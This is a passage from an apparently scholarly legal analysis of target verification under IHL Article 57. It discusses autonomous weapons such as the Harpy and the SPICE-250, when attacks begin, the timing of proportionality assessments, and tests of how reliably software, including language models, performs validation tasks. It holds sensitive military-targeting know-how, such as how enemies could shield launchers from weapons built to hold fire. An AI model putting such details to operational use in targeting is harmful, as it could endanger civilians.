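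Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of a weapon that hunts tanks. A commander could limit the civilian harm allowed for each tank to one civilian, which they consider generally reasonable in a high-intensity war. If the war were going so well that destroying a tank no longer justified any civilian death, the commander would not use a weapon with a fixed limit. A more flexible weapon might raise the limit when it found a concentration of tanks, or change it depending on whether a tank was heading towards or away from the front. In all these cases a person has exercised discretion, though earlier and in more general terms than a pilot would.

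How much of Lieblich and Benvenisti's argument still stands depends on the target. Whether a vehicle is a Scud launcher is a question of fact, and once a commander has reasonably decided that destroying enemy launchers in this area brings a definite military advantage, little discretion remains. The warehouse is different, because its status depends on what goes on inside and on what destroying it now would achieve. Those judgements concern one building on one day, so nobody can make them for all warehouses in advance. The argument therefore counts against applying a fixed rule to such targets. It would not rule out a machine that could weigh the evidence in each case as a competent officer would, unless discretion is by definition something only humans have, and the treaty contains no such definition.

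### Whether a machine can doubt

Damian Copeland argues, as Sari reports it, that some rules use terms such as "recognise" and "doubt" that clearly presuppose human cognition. Copeland's clearest case is the presumption in Article 52(3) that, "in case of doubt", a house or a school is not contributing to military action. Copeland concludes that a state may require, as a matter of law, that people perform or directly control the functions governed by such rules, which is a weaker claim than that every state must do so.

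Sari answers that the presumption prescribes what to do when the evidence falls short but not who or what must apply it. Suppose a commander sets a munition to attack only at 95 percent confidence or above, and it scores a vehicle at 91 percent. The munition flies on, treating the vehicle as protected, as the presumption requires, even though nothing on board experienced doubt. Whether 95 percent was the right level is a question about the commander's choice and the quality of the system.

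This reply succeeds as a matter of law, but it depends on the score accurately reflecting how certain the identification is. Software that can only choose between "launcher" and "fuel truck" may give an ice-cream van a high score as one of them, whereas a person looking at the same picture might doubt what it showed. A system applies the presumption only if its score falls when the object is unfamiliar. The threshold may also have to vary by target. If Schmitt and Schauss are right that the required certainty depends on the stakes, a single threshold for a whole mission will be too low for some targets unless the commander sets it for the worst case.

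The word "recognise" raises a similar problem. Article 41 of the Protocol protects a fighter whom attackers recognise, or should recognise in the circumstances, as out of action through capture, surrender, wounds or sickness. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a recent defence of autonomous weapons, stresses that surrendering soldiers must express their intention clearly, so attackers do not have to guess it. It treats laying down arms and raising both hands as patterns that machines can already recognise reliably. It adds that the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them, and holds a pilot to a lower standard than an infantryman clearing the same trench.

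The ICRC considers such gestures much harder to read. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle may look like one about to shoulder it. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because Belgium and France treat it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. The ICRC concludes that only humans can reliably assess the context. However, reliability can be tested, and the word "recognise" does not determine whether machines would pass. If they failed, using them against people would be unlawful because they would strike protected people, whether or not recognition is something only humans can do.

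### Human reasoning and dignity

Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, defends a human requirement but does not base it on the limits of machines. He concedes that nothing in IHL as such prohibits autonomous weapons from applying the targeting rules if they can comply with them. He rejects the argument that machines must be unlawful because they feel no compassion, since IHL requires respect according to objective criteria, not mercy. He also expects machines to outperform soldiers in some situations because they do not tire and can wait longer before firing.

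Saxon objects that final decisions about precautions require weighing military necessity against humanity. He considers thinking through such questions central to personal autonomy, and argues that handing that thinking to a machine damages human dignity, which he regards as the reason IHL exists. He concludes that commanders and operators who can exercise judgement over the weapon and interact with it must remain responsible for the precautions in Article 57. He would let machines gather data, estimate damage and even combine information to identify people and objects as friendly or enemy. He also sees no need for human involvement in instinctive decisions such as those in close-quarters combat.

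Boothby has suggested that planners can sometimes determine before a mission that programmed attacks will comply with the law in all foreseeable circumstances. Saxon replies that such planning brings the weapon only "to the entrance of the battlespace". He argues that conditions in war change too much for anyone to program every contingency, so the planner leaves many of the remaining decisions to the software, intentionally or by default. He accepts Boothby's point for relatively depopulated or exclusively military areas, where little is likely to change.

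Critics could say that this reverses the purpose of IHL. If autonomous swarms made wars shorter, or could stop an armed group's mistreatment of prisoners sooner than soldiers could, refusing to use them for the sake of dignity would lead to more deaths. Saxon agrees that dignity might require their use in such a case. But he argues that commanders recognise exceptional cases through training and experience, and that they will not gain that experience once autonomous weapons become the default.

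This is a serious reason for a policy of keeping people involved, but it is harder to turn into a rule of existing law. The most obvious legal basis is the Martens Clause, which places people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover. Saxon notes that these phrases do not usually make a weapon unlawful on their own, and that public conscience on autonomous weapons was still evolving when he wrote. Even if the argument is right, it applies more directly to proportionality than to verification, because deciding how many civilian deaths would be excessive involves weighing values, while establishing whether crates contain rockets mostly does not.

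### When "everything feasible" includes a person

None of these arguments establishes that a human must verify every target. But attackers must do everything feasible to verify targets, and asking a person to check is often feasible, so they may not leave people out whenever they like. According to Sari, the duty requires human involvement, other things being equal, if people can practicably carry out some or all of the verification with more confidence than the machine. If involving them would slow an attack until its military advantage had essentially gone, the law may permit a machine to carry out all four components of verification. The machine must then be able to verify targets above the threshold of doubt, and the military benefit of relying on it must outweigh the likely humanitarian harm.

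People who disagree about delegation come close to agreeing that the law can rule out using an autonomous weapon alone when another method would work better. Boothby holds that if a crewed mission can meet the duty to verify and an autonomous one cannot, the attacker should send the crewed mission. Schmitt and Thurnher say that a force may not use an autonomous weapon on its own if outside means of identification are militarily feasible and would measurably improve the result. The ICRC says that the rules on precautions may require an attacker to choose a different weapon if that would let a person intervene before the strike and so reduce civilian harm. Daniele Amoroso goes further and, according to Sari, holds that the duty to verify requires human involvement in all circumstances.

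An attacker can usually use both a machine and a person, so Sari's comparison between the two should instead be between the machine alone and the machine with a person checking it. A person can improve the result even if he is less accurate than the software. Suppose, with invented figures, that software wrongly approves 4 in every 100 civilian buildings, while a human reviewer working alone wrongly approves 6. If they make their mistakes independently and an attack needs both approvals, they would both wrongly approve only about 1 building in 400. If the reviewer simply accepts whatever the software proposes, the figure goes back to 4 in 100, so the legal case for involving a person depends on that person actually checking the targets.

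The duty to do everything feasible also includes running software that would catch errors the staff miss, if the force has it reasonably available. A commander who refused to run it out of respect for human judgement could breach the same article as one who refused to let an analyst examine the images.

The weak point is that attackers partly determine what is feasible. A state could buy a munition with no data link and then argue that no operator could have looked through its camera. The same problem affects the argument in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that the law expects less of attackers who can see less. The ICRC rightly holds that using an autonomous weapon cannot justify leaving out a precaution, and that the precautions to consider include those that another available weapon would have allowed. The commander must therefore justify choosing the munition without the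 link over one that has it.

Speed is a harder problem. Saxon fears that weapons will eventually act so fast that every threat is immediate and deliberate assessment becomes impossible or suicidal. If both sides adopt such weapons, waiting for a person may become infeasible in more and more situations, and human involvement would shrink without any change in the law. The feasibility test cannot prevent this, because what is feasible depends partly on military considerations at the time.

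### A missile and a target list

If a ship's gun can reach two kilometres, an anti-ship missile flying just above the waves at 300 metres a second crosses that distance in under seven seconds. Article 57 still applies to the ship's defensive fire, because the Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence".

A sailor asked to approve the shot would see much the same radar data as the gun's computer and would have almost no time to add anything. The missile is a military objective by nature, and its speed, height and course distinguish it from an airliner. Waiting for approval would endanger the ship and its crew for little or no gain in accuracy, so the feasibility test does not require human approval.

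The crew still decide when to switch the gun to automatic, check for civilian traffic nearby, and watch the gun so that they can stop it. The ICRC notes that people supervise almost all current autonomous weapons in real time, including guns of this type. Schmitt and Thurnher add that if a weapon has sensors that can tell military from civilian aircraft, it would clearly be unlawful to leave them off where civilian aircraft might be present. So although the crew need not approve a shot when they have only seven seconds, they are still responsible for preparing carefully in the hours before.

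Suppose a headquarters has three weeks to compile a list of warehouses to strike, and software has produced 1,000 candidates from satellite images and intercepted communications. If a proper human review takes two hours per candidate, seventeen reviewers working 40 hours a week could finish the 2,000 hours of review in time. Because warehouses don't move, reviewers can request another surveillance flight, call a liaison officer who knows the town, or notice that the software has counted one report twice. Human review is plainly feasible here, so the attacker has to carry it out unless it adds nothing to accuracy.

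The headquarters has only three reviewers for 1,000 candidates, but the software's output does not oblige anyone to attack all 1,000 buildings. The reviewers can properly check 180 in the time available, and the rest can wait. The shortage of reviewers would be a stronger justification for skipping checks if some of the warehouses were about to send out drones. The commander could then have those checked first and, if time still ran out, would have to justify each unreviewed strike by the consequences of waiting. A general wish to strike more targets each day would not be enough. Every extra check slows an attacker down, so the duty to verify would require very little if speed alone were an excuse.

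### What this means for validation at headquarters

The ICRC's position paper excludes decision-support systems, so its non-delegation claim does not directly cover software that moves an entry from the candidate list to the joint target list. But the same reasoning applies. If people must determine the lawfulness of the attacks they plan, it should make no difference whether the machine that replaces them is in a munition or an office. If anything, the argument is stronger at headquarters. Validation is the stage of legal characterisation, and in Sari's two examples of existing autonomous weapons, the radar-hunting Harpy and the image-guided SPICE-250, people complete the characterisation of the target category before launch. Software that validated the warehouse would take over this task, which people still perform for both weapons.

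On the feasibility view, the treaty does not forbid validation without a human, but an attacker will rarely be able to justify it. When a board meets days or weeks before a strike, a person has time to read the target folder. The officers who later approve the prioritized list still "decide upon an attack", so they must verify the targets even if software did the formal validation. They may rely on the software's result only if doing so is reasonable and no practicable further check would improve it.

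Software can do more of the verifying in dynamic targeting, where a launcher may escape within minutes and a person has less time to check. It can also do more in routine work on targets that people have already characterised, such as confirming each morning that a known air defence radar is still in place, because a person has less to add. Even when time is short, a duty officer who is already watching the video can often look at the vehicle before approving the strike, and the law requires this if it would help.

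The two main views would give different answers if tests showed that human review no longer made validation more accurate, for instance because reviewers overruled correct rejections more often than they caught mistakes. Under the feasibility test, there would then be no legal reason to require a reviewer, even with three weeks available for review. Saxon would still require a person to make the legal judgement, and so would the ICRC if it extended its claim to headquarters.

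Nothing in this dispute prevents software from taking targets off a list, because Article 57 requires verification before an attack, not before a decision to leave a building alone. A headquarters could therefore let software suspend the warehouse as a target as soon as new images show families moving in, and require a person to review the target folder before the building goes back on the list.

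## When must a target be verified if the weapon itself finds it?

People who pick out a particular building or vehicle can finish all four components of verification before they release a weapon at it. When a weapon searches for its own target, the commander has approved a category by launch, such as enemy air defence radars, but does not yet know the particular object that Article 57 requires people to verify.

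Richard Moyes describes the difference in *Target profiles* (2019), a paper for the British non-profit Article 36. A person using a rifle or an ordinary bomb decides where and when force will land, whereas a person using a weapon that finds its own target decides only what the force should land on, and has to describe that in a profile a sensor can measure. An anti-personnel mine meant for enemy soldiers might explode under any weight above ten kilograms, so a child or a goat could also set it off. Radar signatures and camera images allow much more specific profiles, but Moyes maintains that a profile can only approximate what its designers intended.

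### A weapon that listens for radar

Israel Aerospace Industries makes the Harpy, a loitering munition for destroying enemy air defences. Before launch, people program it with an area to search and a library of the signals that hostile radars emit. They don't need to know where any radar is. The Harpy flies to the area and circles. When it detects a signal, it compares it with the library and dives on the source if the match is good enough. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the weapon breaks off the attack. A Brookings article that Sari cites puts the search time at two and a half hours and the range at more than 300 miles.

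Before launch, people decide that active hostile air defence radars are military objectives, which completes the legal characterisation. They also build the library of radar signals and set the confidence required for a match. In flight, the Harpy collects the remaining information by sensing emissions, checks its reliability by matching them against the library, and singles out the target by classifying a particular emitter as one of the hostile radars.

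Sari considers the machine's share of verification modest. The signal that triggers the Harpy also defines the target category, so the weapon does not separately assess what the object is. It also strikes as soon as it confirms the match, which leaves little time for circumstances to change. But a decoy transmitter could imitate the signal, and a genuine signal does not show whether civilians live next to the antenna.

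### A bomb that recognises what it sees

The SPICE-250, a guided munition from another Israeli manufacturer, Rafael, relies on a camera. Before the strike, its software learns the visual features of a type of target. Near the target area, the weapon compares its camera images with those features and homes in, either on its own or under human supervision.

In standard use, the pilot selects the type of target and assigns each weapon a particular target, so a person has chosen what to attack. Rafael lets customers decide, through their policy and rules of engagement, whether a weapon that can't find its assigned target may attack something else. The company has also described automatic selection of a secondary target as a possible upgrade. A change of policy or software could therefore let the weapon select its own targets.

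Sari considers a more autonomous configuration, in which such a weapon searches an area for mobile air defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions nobody knows. Before launch, people decide that both types are military objectives, approve the profiles, and set the required confidence and the rules for ranking targets. After launch, the weapon classifies each vehicle it detects, ranks those that qualify, picks one, tracks it and confirms the match before striking.

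| Component | Harpy | SPICE-250 searching an area |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People compile the signal library; the weapon detects emissions | People prepare the target profiles; the weapon observes the area |
| Assessing reliability | People set the required confidence; the weapon tests each signal | People set the required confidence; the weapon tests each vehicle's appearance |
| Legal characterisation | People, before launch | People, before launch, for each type of vehicle |
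| Individuation | The weapon, just before it dives | The weapon, which must also track the vehicle until impact |

The SPICE-250's share is larger because a vehicle's appearance is only indirect evidence that it is a lawful target. Tracks and a long barrel suggest a self-propelled gun, but some construction machines have tracks and a long boom. The weapon must also keep tracking the right vehicle from detection to impact, perhaps while several drive off together.

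The table also assumes that the learning stops before launch, as Rafael describes it. Sari notes that if the software adjusted its profiles or confidence thresholds in flight, it would be hard to say whether it was applying the operator's legal category or making a new one. The ICRC considers a learning weapon likely to be indiscriminate by nature, and therefore unlawful, if its behaviour changes unforeseeably after activation.

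### When the attack begins

Distinction, proportionality and many precautions apply to "attacks", so when an attack starts affects when people must make their legal assessments. The Protocol's definition of an attack does not specify when one starts or ends.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a 2021 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac suggest two ways to find the starting point. One is to ask when a person or object first comes into direct danger. For a Harpy, that might be when it starts comparing signals with its library, identifies an emitter as a possible target, or selects that emitter to strike.

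The other way is to look for the human act that starts the violence. A 1996 treaty on mines applies its ban on indiscriminate use to the placing of a mine, and the nearest equivalent for an autonomous weapon is probably its activation. Boulanin and colleagues allow a possible exception for weapons that people activate far from the area the weapon will search. Sari adds that a mine waits passively to be triggered, whereas a Harpy searches for targets.

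The US government suggested in 2019 that activating a weapon might not in itself be an attack, and that a single firing might be only part of one. Jonathan Kwik, whom Sari cites, traces much of the dispute over the legality of autonomous weapons to the question of what counts as an attack. The narrowest reading treats each firing as a separate attack, which Kwik thinks would essentially rule these weapons out.

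The end of an attack can matter as much. If an operator changes the weapon's target profile in mid-flight from radars to rocket launchers, that may start a new attack, while a pause in the original attack might not. A new attack would presumably need a new legal assessment.

### The ICRC's answer: judge every strike at activation

The ICRC treats each strike on a person or object as an attack that began when someone activated the weapon. It bases this on a comparison with mines and on its view that people must make the legal assessments, which they can do only before activation. Those assessments must cover every strike the weapon could make in its area of operation while it is active, allowing for changes that people can reasonably foresee.

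Suppose a weapon strikes the first large, hot engine it detects in a valley with 24 enemy lorries and one civilian lorry. If it is equally likely to detect any of them first, the chance of hitting the civilian lorry is 4 percent. The ICRC would not allow this launch, because it considers activating a weapon against military vehicles indiscriminate when the user can reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it. The ICRC sees less risk in a weapon that responds to the signature of a type of enemy submarine, because a merchant ship is unlikely to match that signature.

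The ICRC's own requirements raise a difficulty beyond Sari's objection that there is nothing yet to verify at activation. The ICRC wants attackers to collect and analyse information up to the launch of an attack and, as far as feasible, during it, and holds that advance instructions alone are not sufficient. In the Lieber Institute article, Sari points out that if the attack starts at activation, the whole search takes place during the attack. Something must therefore evaluate information during the search, and in a weapon that selects its own targets, that is the machine.

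The ICRC could reply that a person should verify the target, since it also wants users to be able to monitor these weapons, intervene and switch them off. That is reasonable for a weapon with a reliable link and an operator who has time to act, but as a general rule it would go further than many states accept. Boulanin and colleagues report the objection that a duty of active supervision could make existing fire-and-forget missiles unlawful, because nobody can recall them after launch.

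### Sari's answer: the duty stays open until the weapon identifies its target

Sari concludes that the duty to verify a target continues past activation, until the weapon has identified the particular object it will strike.

In the valley, verification therefore depends on the weapon's sensor. A heat sensor that can't distinguish a military lorry from a civilian one adds nothing to what the planners knew at launch, and the 96 percent chance of hitting an enemy lorry comes entirely from the mix of traffic. A camera that could reliably distinguish them would provide evidence about the specific lorry it detects, as Article 57 requires.

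This reading fits the wording of the article better than the ICRC's, but it is awkward because the duty belongs to people, and no person can do anything more to perform it once a weapon without a data link has been launched. Sari insists that commanders remain fully bound, and that they must equip the system for its tasks and provide for human input where necessary. They can make those arrangements only before launch. If the weapon then hits the civilian lorry, a court judging the commander would have to ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the weapon at launch.

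### A third answer: judge the planners' conduct at launch

Other lawyers focus on the moment of launch. If verification is a duty of conduct, planners can fulfil it by setting sound parameters and launching only when they reasonably expect lawful results. Sassòli lends some support to this approach with his view that planners may be far from the attack if they define those parameters. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) also lend it some support by arguing that some conceivable autonomous weapons might be unlawful in themselves, while others are unlawful only when someone uses them contrary to the law.

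Boulanin and colleagues describe, without taking sides, a group of states and experts who would accept full autonomy on similar terms. For this group, the user must be able to predict that the weapon will make the required evaluations accurately and as intended in the conditions it will meet.

On this approach, the 4 percent risk would not automatically rule out the launch. The planners would have to show that the risk was reasonable and that they had no feasible way to reduce it, such as waiting for the civilian lorry to leave. They would also have to limit how long they relied on their assessment. Boulanin and colleagues found that the dominant view among states is that the assessment must be closer to the use of force when the area is more changeable and civilians are more likely to be present. If the planners know that the road through the valley opens to civilian traffic at eight, they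 should set the weapon to stop searching before then.

Expecting a weapon to work well is different from checking its target. If planners could finish verifying the target at launch, an operator with a live video link would have to call off a strike on a school bus if he noticed the bus, but he would have no duty to watch the video. That is hard to reconcile with a duty to keep doing everything feasible to verify the target until the strike.

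The conditions in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (Sassòli, 2014) also extend past launch. They require the system to constantly receive updated information on military advantage, so that it can determine what is a military objective and apply the proportionality rule.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating the question of when verification is complete as the same as whether a commander broke the law. Sari is right that verification is incomplete until a person or a machine has confirmed what the weapon is about to strike. But whether a commander broke the law depends on what he did while he could still affect the result. If he can't contact the weapon after launch, he needs good grounds before launch to believe that it will do the remaining verification properly. If the sensor is crude, he may have such grounds only if, as the ICRC asks, nothing in the area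 could trigger an unlawful strike. If a communication link remains after launch, people must keep using it as far as is feasible.

### Why nobody can finish the proportionality assessment at launch

Both the expected civilian harm and the expected military advantage depend on which target the weapon finds. Suppose a Harpy searches an area with two radars, one on a bare hilltop and one on the roof of a block of flats. The same warhead might harm nobody at the first site and dozens of people at the second. The military advantage also varies, because destroying another radar may add little if an earlier strike has already opened a safe route for the attacker's aircraft.

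Sari argues that the proportionality rule applies only once the weapon has selected a specific military objective, and that nobody can complete the assessment before then. Boothby would apply the rule earlier, during the process that leads to that selection. Amoroso accepts a proportionality assessment fixed at the planning stage only for non-loitering weapons on deliberate targeting missions, which would exclude the Harpy.

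Sari argues that those who plan an attack must still ensure that a person or the system makes the assessment in time. A commander therefore could not escape responsibility by launching over a city and claiming that the rule did not apply yet. The ICRC addresses this problem more directly by requiring users to ensure before activation that no possible strike would be disproportionate. It considers this particularly challenging in cities, where military and civilian objects are mixed and damage to infrastructure can harm people far from the strike.

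The ICRC accepts that when several strikes form one larger attack, such as loitering weapons hitting the radars of an air defence system, the commander may assess the advantage of each strike in light of the whole attack. If the strikes are not connected in this way, the advantage of each one has to justify the harm on its own.

Article 57(3) raises the same problem of timing. When several military objectives would offer a similar advantage, attackers must choose the one they can attack with the least expected danger to civilians. Planners can't make this comparison before the targets have been found, so a SPICE-250 that ranked its own targets would have to make it in flight. If it were programmed to rank by military value alone, it might select a gun outside a school over one of equal military value in a field.

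A Harpy that dives on the first match does not compare targets. Sari suggests the rule may apply where a system chooses between several targets rather than striking the first that qualifies. But a commander who picked a first-match weapon when one that could compare targets was available would still have to justify that choice.

### Three designs and what they cost

Sari sees three ways to deal with assessments that still have to be made after launch. The weapon can return the decision to a person, make the assessment itself, or break off the attack whenever an assessment is needed.

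The weapon can return the decision to a person only if it sends them enough sensor data to judge the likely harm. This leaves the proportionality judgment to a human but will almost certainly slow the attack, and a mobile launcher may be gone by the time the operator answers. It also gives up one of the military attractions of autonomy that Boulanin and colleagues describe, the ability to operate where communications are denied.

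Letting the machine assess proportionality preserves the speed. Sari reports near-universal agreement that current AI lacks the sophistication for such contextual, value-based judgements, although the works cited in support date from 2016 to 2024, a long period in this field. Even with better software, a weapon circling a valley could not detect that the front had moved or that the commander's plan had changed. It would need the constant updates that Sassòli calls for, and so would still depend on a communications link.

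Breaking off the attack is the least technically demanding option, because the weapon only has to detect that civilians or civilian objects are at risk and then stop. But this makes the weapon less useful militarily. Proportionality covers property as well as people, so, as Sari points out, the weapon would have to spare a target whenever the attack could be expected to damage a civilian object. A parked car or a garden shed could be enough to stop an attack, and an enemy who learned this could protect a launcher by keeping it near a row of cars.

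Article 36 has a more basic objection to weapons that hold fire when they recognise something protected. The law presumes that people are civilians in case of doubt, but such a weapon would spare only what matched a stored picture of a civilian or an ambulance. An ambulance with mud over its markings might not match. Commanders might also launch in places they would otherwise have avoided, trusting the weapon not to hit anything protected. Moyes suggests that they should not count on this function when they estimate civilian harm, so that it can only add protection. He finds the function more manageable in settings such as a ship's missile defences, which could stop firing when they detected the radar signature of an aircraft about to cross the line of fire.

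None of these designs would help much with a weapon that senses only radar emissions, which is how the Harpy's maker describes the Harpy. Such a weapon has no image of the clinic to send to an operator, and it cannot detect the clinic in order to assess the risk or break off the attack. Unless another sensor supplies that image, the planners have to deal with the risk before launch, by choosing an area and a time in which they have good reason to believe that any radar the weapon finds will be well away from civilians.

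## Which parts of validation can software do, and how reliably?

Software can already do much of the work behind a validation decision. It is best at measuring things and looking them up, and worst at establishing what people are using a building for. No existing system does all of validation, so the evidence comes from tests of separate tasks.

Software can perform well on each validation task and still perform poorly overall. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides the use of such software into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location, and argues that attackers must take precautions against false positives at every stage. If a system got each of the three right 95 percent of the time, and its errors were unrelated, it would get all three right only about 86 percent of the time.

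### Combining reports about one target

Fusion software combines reports from different sources, such as a radar return, an intercepted call and an informant's tip. It first has to establish whether they concern the same object, usually by comparing times, positions and descriptions. It can then update a probability as each report comes in, as when the film of the crates raised the probability for the drone warehouse from 66 to 88 percent.

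That calculation works only if the reports are independent. Suppose the film reaches the software twice, once from the drone unit and once in a summary that an allied headquarters wrote after watching it. Software that counts both would go from 66 to 97 percent, although nobody has learned anything new. In an article for the Modern War Institute, the retired US Army targeting officer Jesse Crifasi describes a study of AI methods for targeting that rejected naive Bayes, a common technique, because it treats variables such as speed, altitude and heading as independent. The study also rejected random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, because they could not explain their answers. A reviewer who can't see which reports produced a score has little chance of noticing the duplicate.

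Software can avoid double counting if every report carries a record of where its information came from, but informants and allied services often don't supply one.

### Recognising a vehicle

Recognition software finds places in an image that may contain a target and then classifies what is there. It classifies by comparing the image with patterns it learned from labelled examples, so the quality of those examples limits its accuracy. Much of the published research uses synthetic aperture radar, which produces images of the ground at night and through cloud. The usual test is MSTAR, a public set of images of military vehicles that US government laboratories collected in 1995 and 1996.

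Scores on MSTAR are close to perfect. Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, adapted a model that answers questions about images and reached 98 percent. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, got 99.1 percent from an ordinary image-recognition network. Shaya then removed the vehicles by blacking out the middle of every image, in both training and testing, which left only a thin frame of surrounding ground. The network still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

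The ground had become a proxy feature, something that correlates with the vehicle type in the training images but is not part of the vehicle. Ramirez and colleagues warn that using two collection sites may have caused this and skewed their results. Some of their vehicles came from a collection at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama and the others from one at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida.

A network shown only the vehicle also scores 98.5 percent on MSTAR, so relying on the proxy doesn't reduce accuracy as long as the background stays the same. Shaya tested changed backgrounds on *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a much larger dataset with 40 civilian vehicle models in five kinds of scene. After training on two simple scenes, the network recognised 96.8 percent of vehicles in new images from those scenes but only 22.8 percent in three cluttered ones. Hiding the background raised accuracy in the cluttered scenes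 to 30.8 percent, so the background had caused some of the errors. A model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did no better.

Telling 40 civilian models apart is harder than telling a tank from a bus, and these figures do not predict the error rate of any military system. The drop matters most because a buyer who saw only the 96.8 percent figure would have had no warning of it.

Accuracy also fell as the radar's downward viewing angle moved further from those in the training images. Average accuracy was 57 percent when the angle differed by 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39 percent when it differed by 30 degrees, and 26 percent when it differed by 45 degrees.

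Shaya also imitated an incomplete reference library, which had test-angle images of 30 vehicle types but not of the other ten. With a gap of 45 degrees, the network recognised the ten missing types only 9 percent of the time and mislabelled 89.5 percent of their images as types that were in the library. It could not label an image "unknown", so it could misidentify a civilian lorry missing from the library as a rocket launcher. The angle is always known, so Shaya suggests a simple safeguard in which software calculates the gap for each candidate type and passes the image to an analyst when the gap is large.

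Armed forces cannot collect images of every enemy vehicle from every side, so developers fill the gaps with simulated images. According to *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025), target-recognition models trained on simulated images generalise poorly to real ones. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) adds that vehicles encountered in operations may differ significantly from the 3D models used in the simulation. An enemy can deliberately increase this difference with nets or sheet metal, or deploy decoys that match the 3D models better than a real vehicle covered in mud does. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) consider it almost impossible to assemble a dataset that captures every aspect of a battlefield.

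Individuation requires the software to recognise one particular vehicle, not just its type. *Front-to-Back* (2026) reports a civilian test of this skill, using 500 cases in which a vehicle left the view of a car's front camera and reappeared in the rear one. Seven general-purpose vision-language models had to pick out the vehicle from at least three candidates. The best model succeeded in 76.6 percent of cases, while 25 human participants reached 92.2 percent on the same cropped images. Finding a truck again after a drone loses it behind a block of flats is a similar problem, but the camera angle is worse and there may be several identical trucks.

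### Checking lists and dates

Checking a no-strike list is the easiest task to automate. Software checks whether a proposed target is within a set distance of the recorded positions of hospitals, schools, places of worship and other protected sites. It can repeat the check for every target each time the list changes, which would be impractical by hand.

A clean result shows only that the list has no entry at that location. A clinic may have opened last month, or the list may place a hospital at its front gate when the bomb will hit the rear wing. The information may also be in a database that the software doesn't search, a failure like the one reported before the Minab school strike. A match is therefore good grounds for stopping an attack, but the lack of one does little to justify approving it.

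Software can partly check whether intelligence is current. It can compare the age of each item in a target folder with a limit for that kind of target, perhaps an hour for a mobile launcher and several months for a bridge. It can also compare new images with old ones and flag changes. But if it reads only the date of a summary written yesterday, it will treat a sighting from three weeks ago as a day old. Comparing images also misses changes indoors. If the drone workshop moves out and a furniture dealer moves in, the roof looks the same. A person could make both mistakes, but may notice the words "three weeks ago" when reading the summary. Modern language models can notice them too, if the folder contains the full text and not just a date field.

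### Judging whether a source is credible

Software can score a source by counting how often later evidence confirmed its reports, and can check whether a new report fits with others. Scoring works for a sensor with thousands of past readings, but less well for an informant, who may have given only four reports, three of them never confirmed. Someone who wants to deceive the attacker can also earn a good score by sending several accurate reports first.

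In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how conflicting intelligence affects language models' military plans. They wrote 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, gave them to nine models in January and February 2026, and scored the resulting plans from 0 to 1 on target selection, allocation of forces, timing and protection of the force's own troops. They then replaced 40 percent of the tactical information with contradictory reports from apparently credible sources. The best model's score (Claude Opus 4.6) fell from 0.84 to 0.48. It fell only to 0.74 when they deleted 40 percent of the information instead.

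The scores alone don't show that models handle contradictions worse than people do. Li and colleagues didn't test human officers, and replacing true reports with false ones would have hurt anyone's plan. It is more worrying that the models tended to pick one version arbitrarily and follow it, without weighing the sources or becoming more cautious. *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL* explains that intelligence analysts who follow their professional standards should, by contrast, be able to tell a commander what is uncertain and what else might explain the evidence.

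### Why legal status depends on the kind of target

A self-propelled gun is a military objective by nature, which means it is lawful to attack because it is artillery. A camera can detect the barrel and turret that make it artillery, so recognising the gun nearly settles its status. Someone still has to check that the crew has not surrendered and that the gun is not a museum exhibit.

A warehouse that becomes a military objective through its use has no such features. Software has to infer the use from traffic, crates, radio signals or informants' reports, and a firm that sells farm equipment could produce most of the same signs. To learn what a drone workshop looks like from above, software would also need images of many buildings whose use somebody had confirmed, and there are few of these because attackers rarely get to inspect what they have bombed. If the building qualifies only by its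 purpose, the military use has not begun, so images cannot show it and the evidence consists of orders, plans and conversations.

Civilians who take a direct part in hostilities are even harder to validate as targets, because attackers may target them only while they do so. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that direct participation means a particular individual's involvement in acts of hostility, as distinct from the general conduct of the war. Software would therefore have to establish what a person is doing, how it connects to the fighting, and whether it is still going on. If a man carried a sack of mortar rounds to a firing position in the morning and a sack of flour to his family in the afternoon, drone footage would show him carrying a sack both times, and a score based on his phone contacts would be the same for both trips.

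According to Altiorem's *The Use of the Lavender in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, facial recognition may help to verify who somebody is but cannot determine that person's legal status. Identity alone would not meet the Israeli Supreme Court's standard in the *Targeted Killings* case.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) objects more generally that decision-support software substitutes statistical inference for the qualitative judgements the law requires. Human analysts also draw inferences from patterns, and every standard of certainty less strict than the ICRC Commentary's allows some risk of error, so the objection can't rule out all use of statistics. It is strongest when the statistics describe a group. Even if seven in ten men with a certain pattern of calls turned out to be fighters, that is little evidence of what a particular man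 with that pattern is doing now.

### How well language models apply the law

Language models can read a whole target folder and produce a legal opinion on it, so they are the most likely candidates for automating legal characterisation. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The best, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, averaged 95.4 percent, and even the weakest averaged 81.1 percent. But the questions mostly require a model to recognise a rule. In one example, an attack is likely to kill 15 civilians, and the correct answer simply states the proportionality principle, so the model does not have to decide whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

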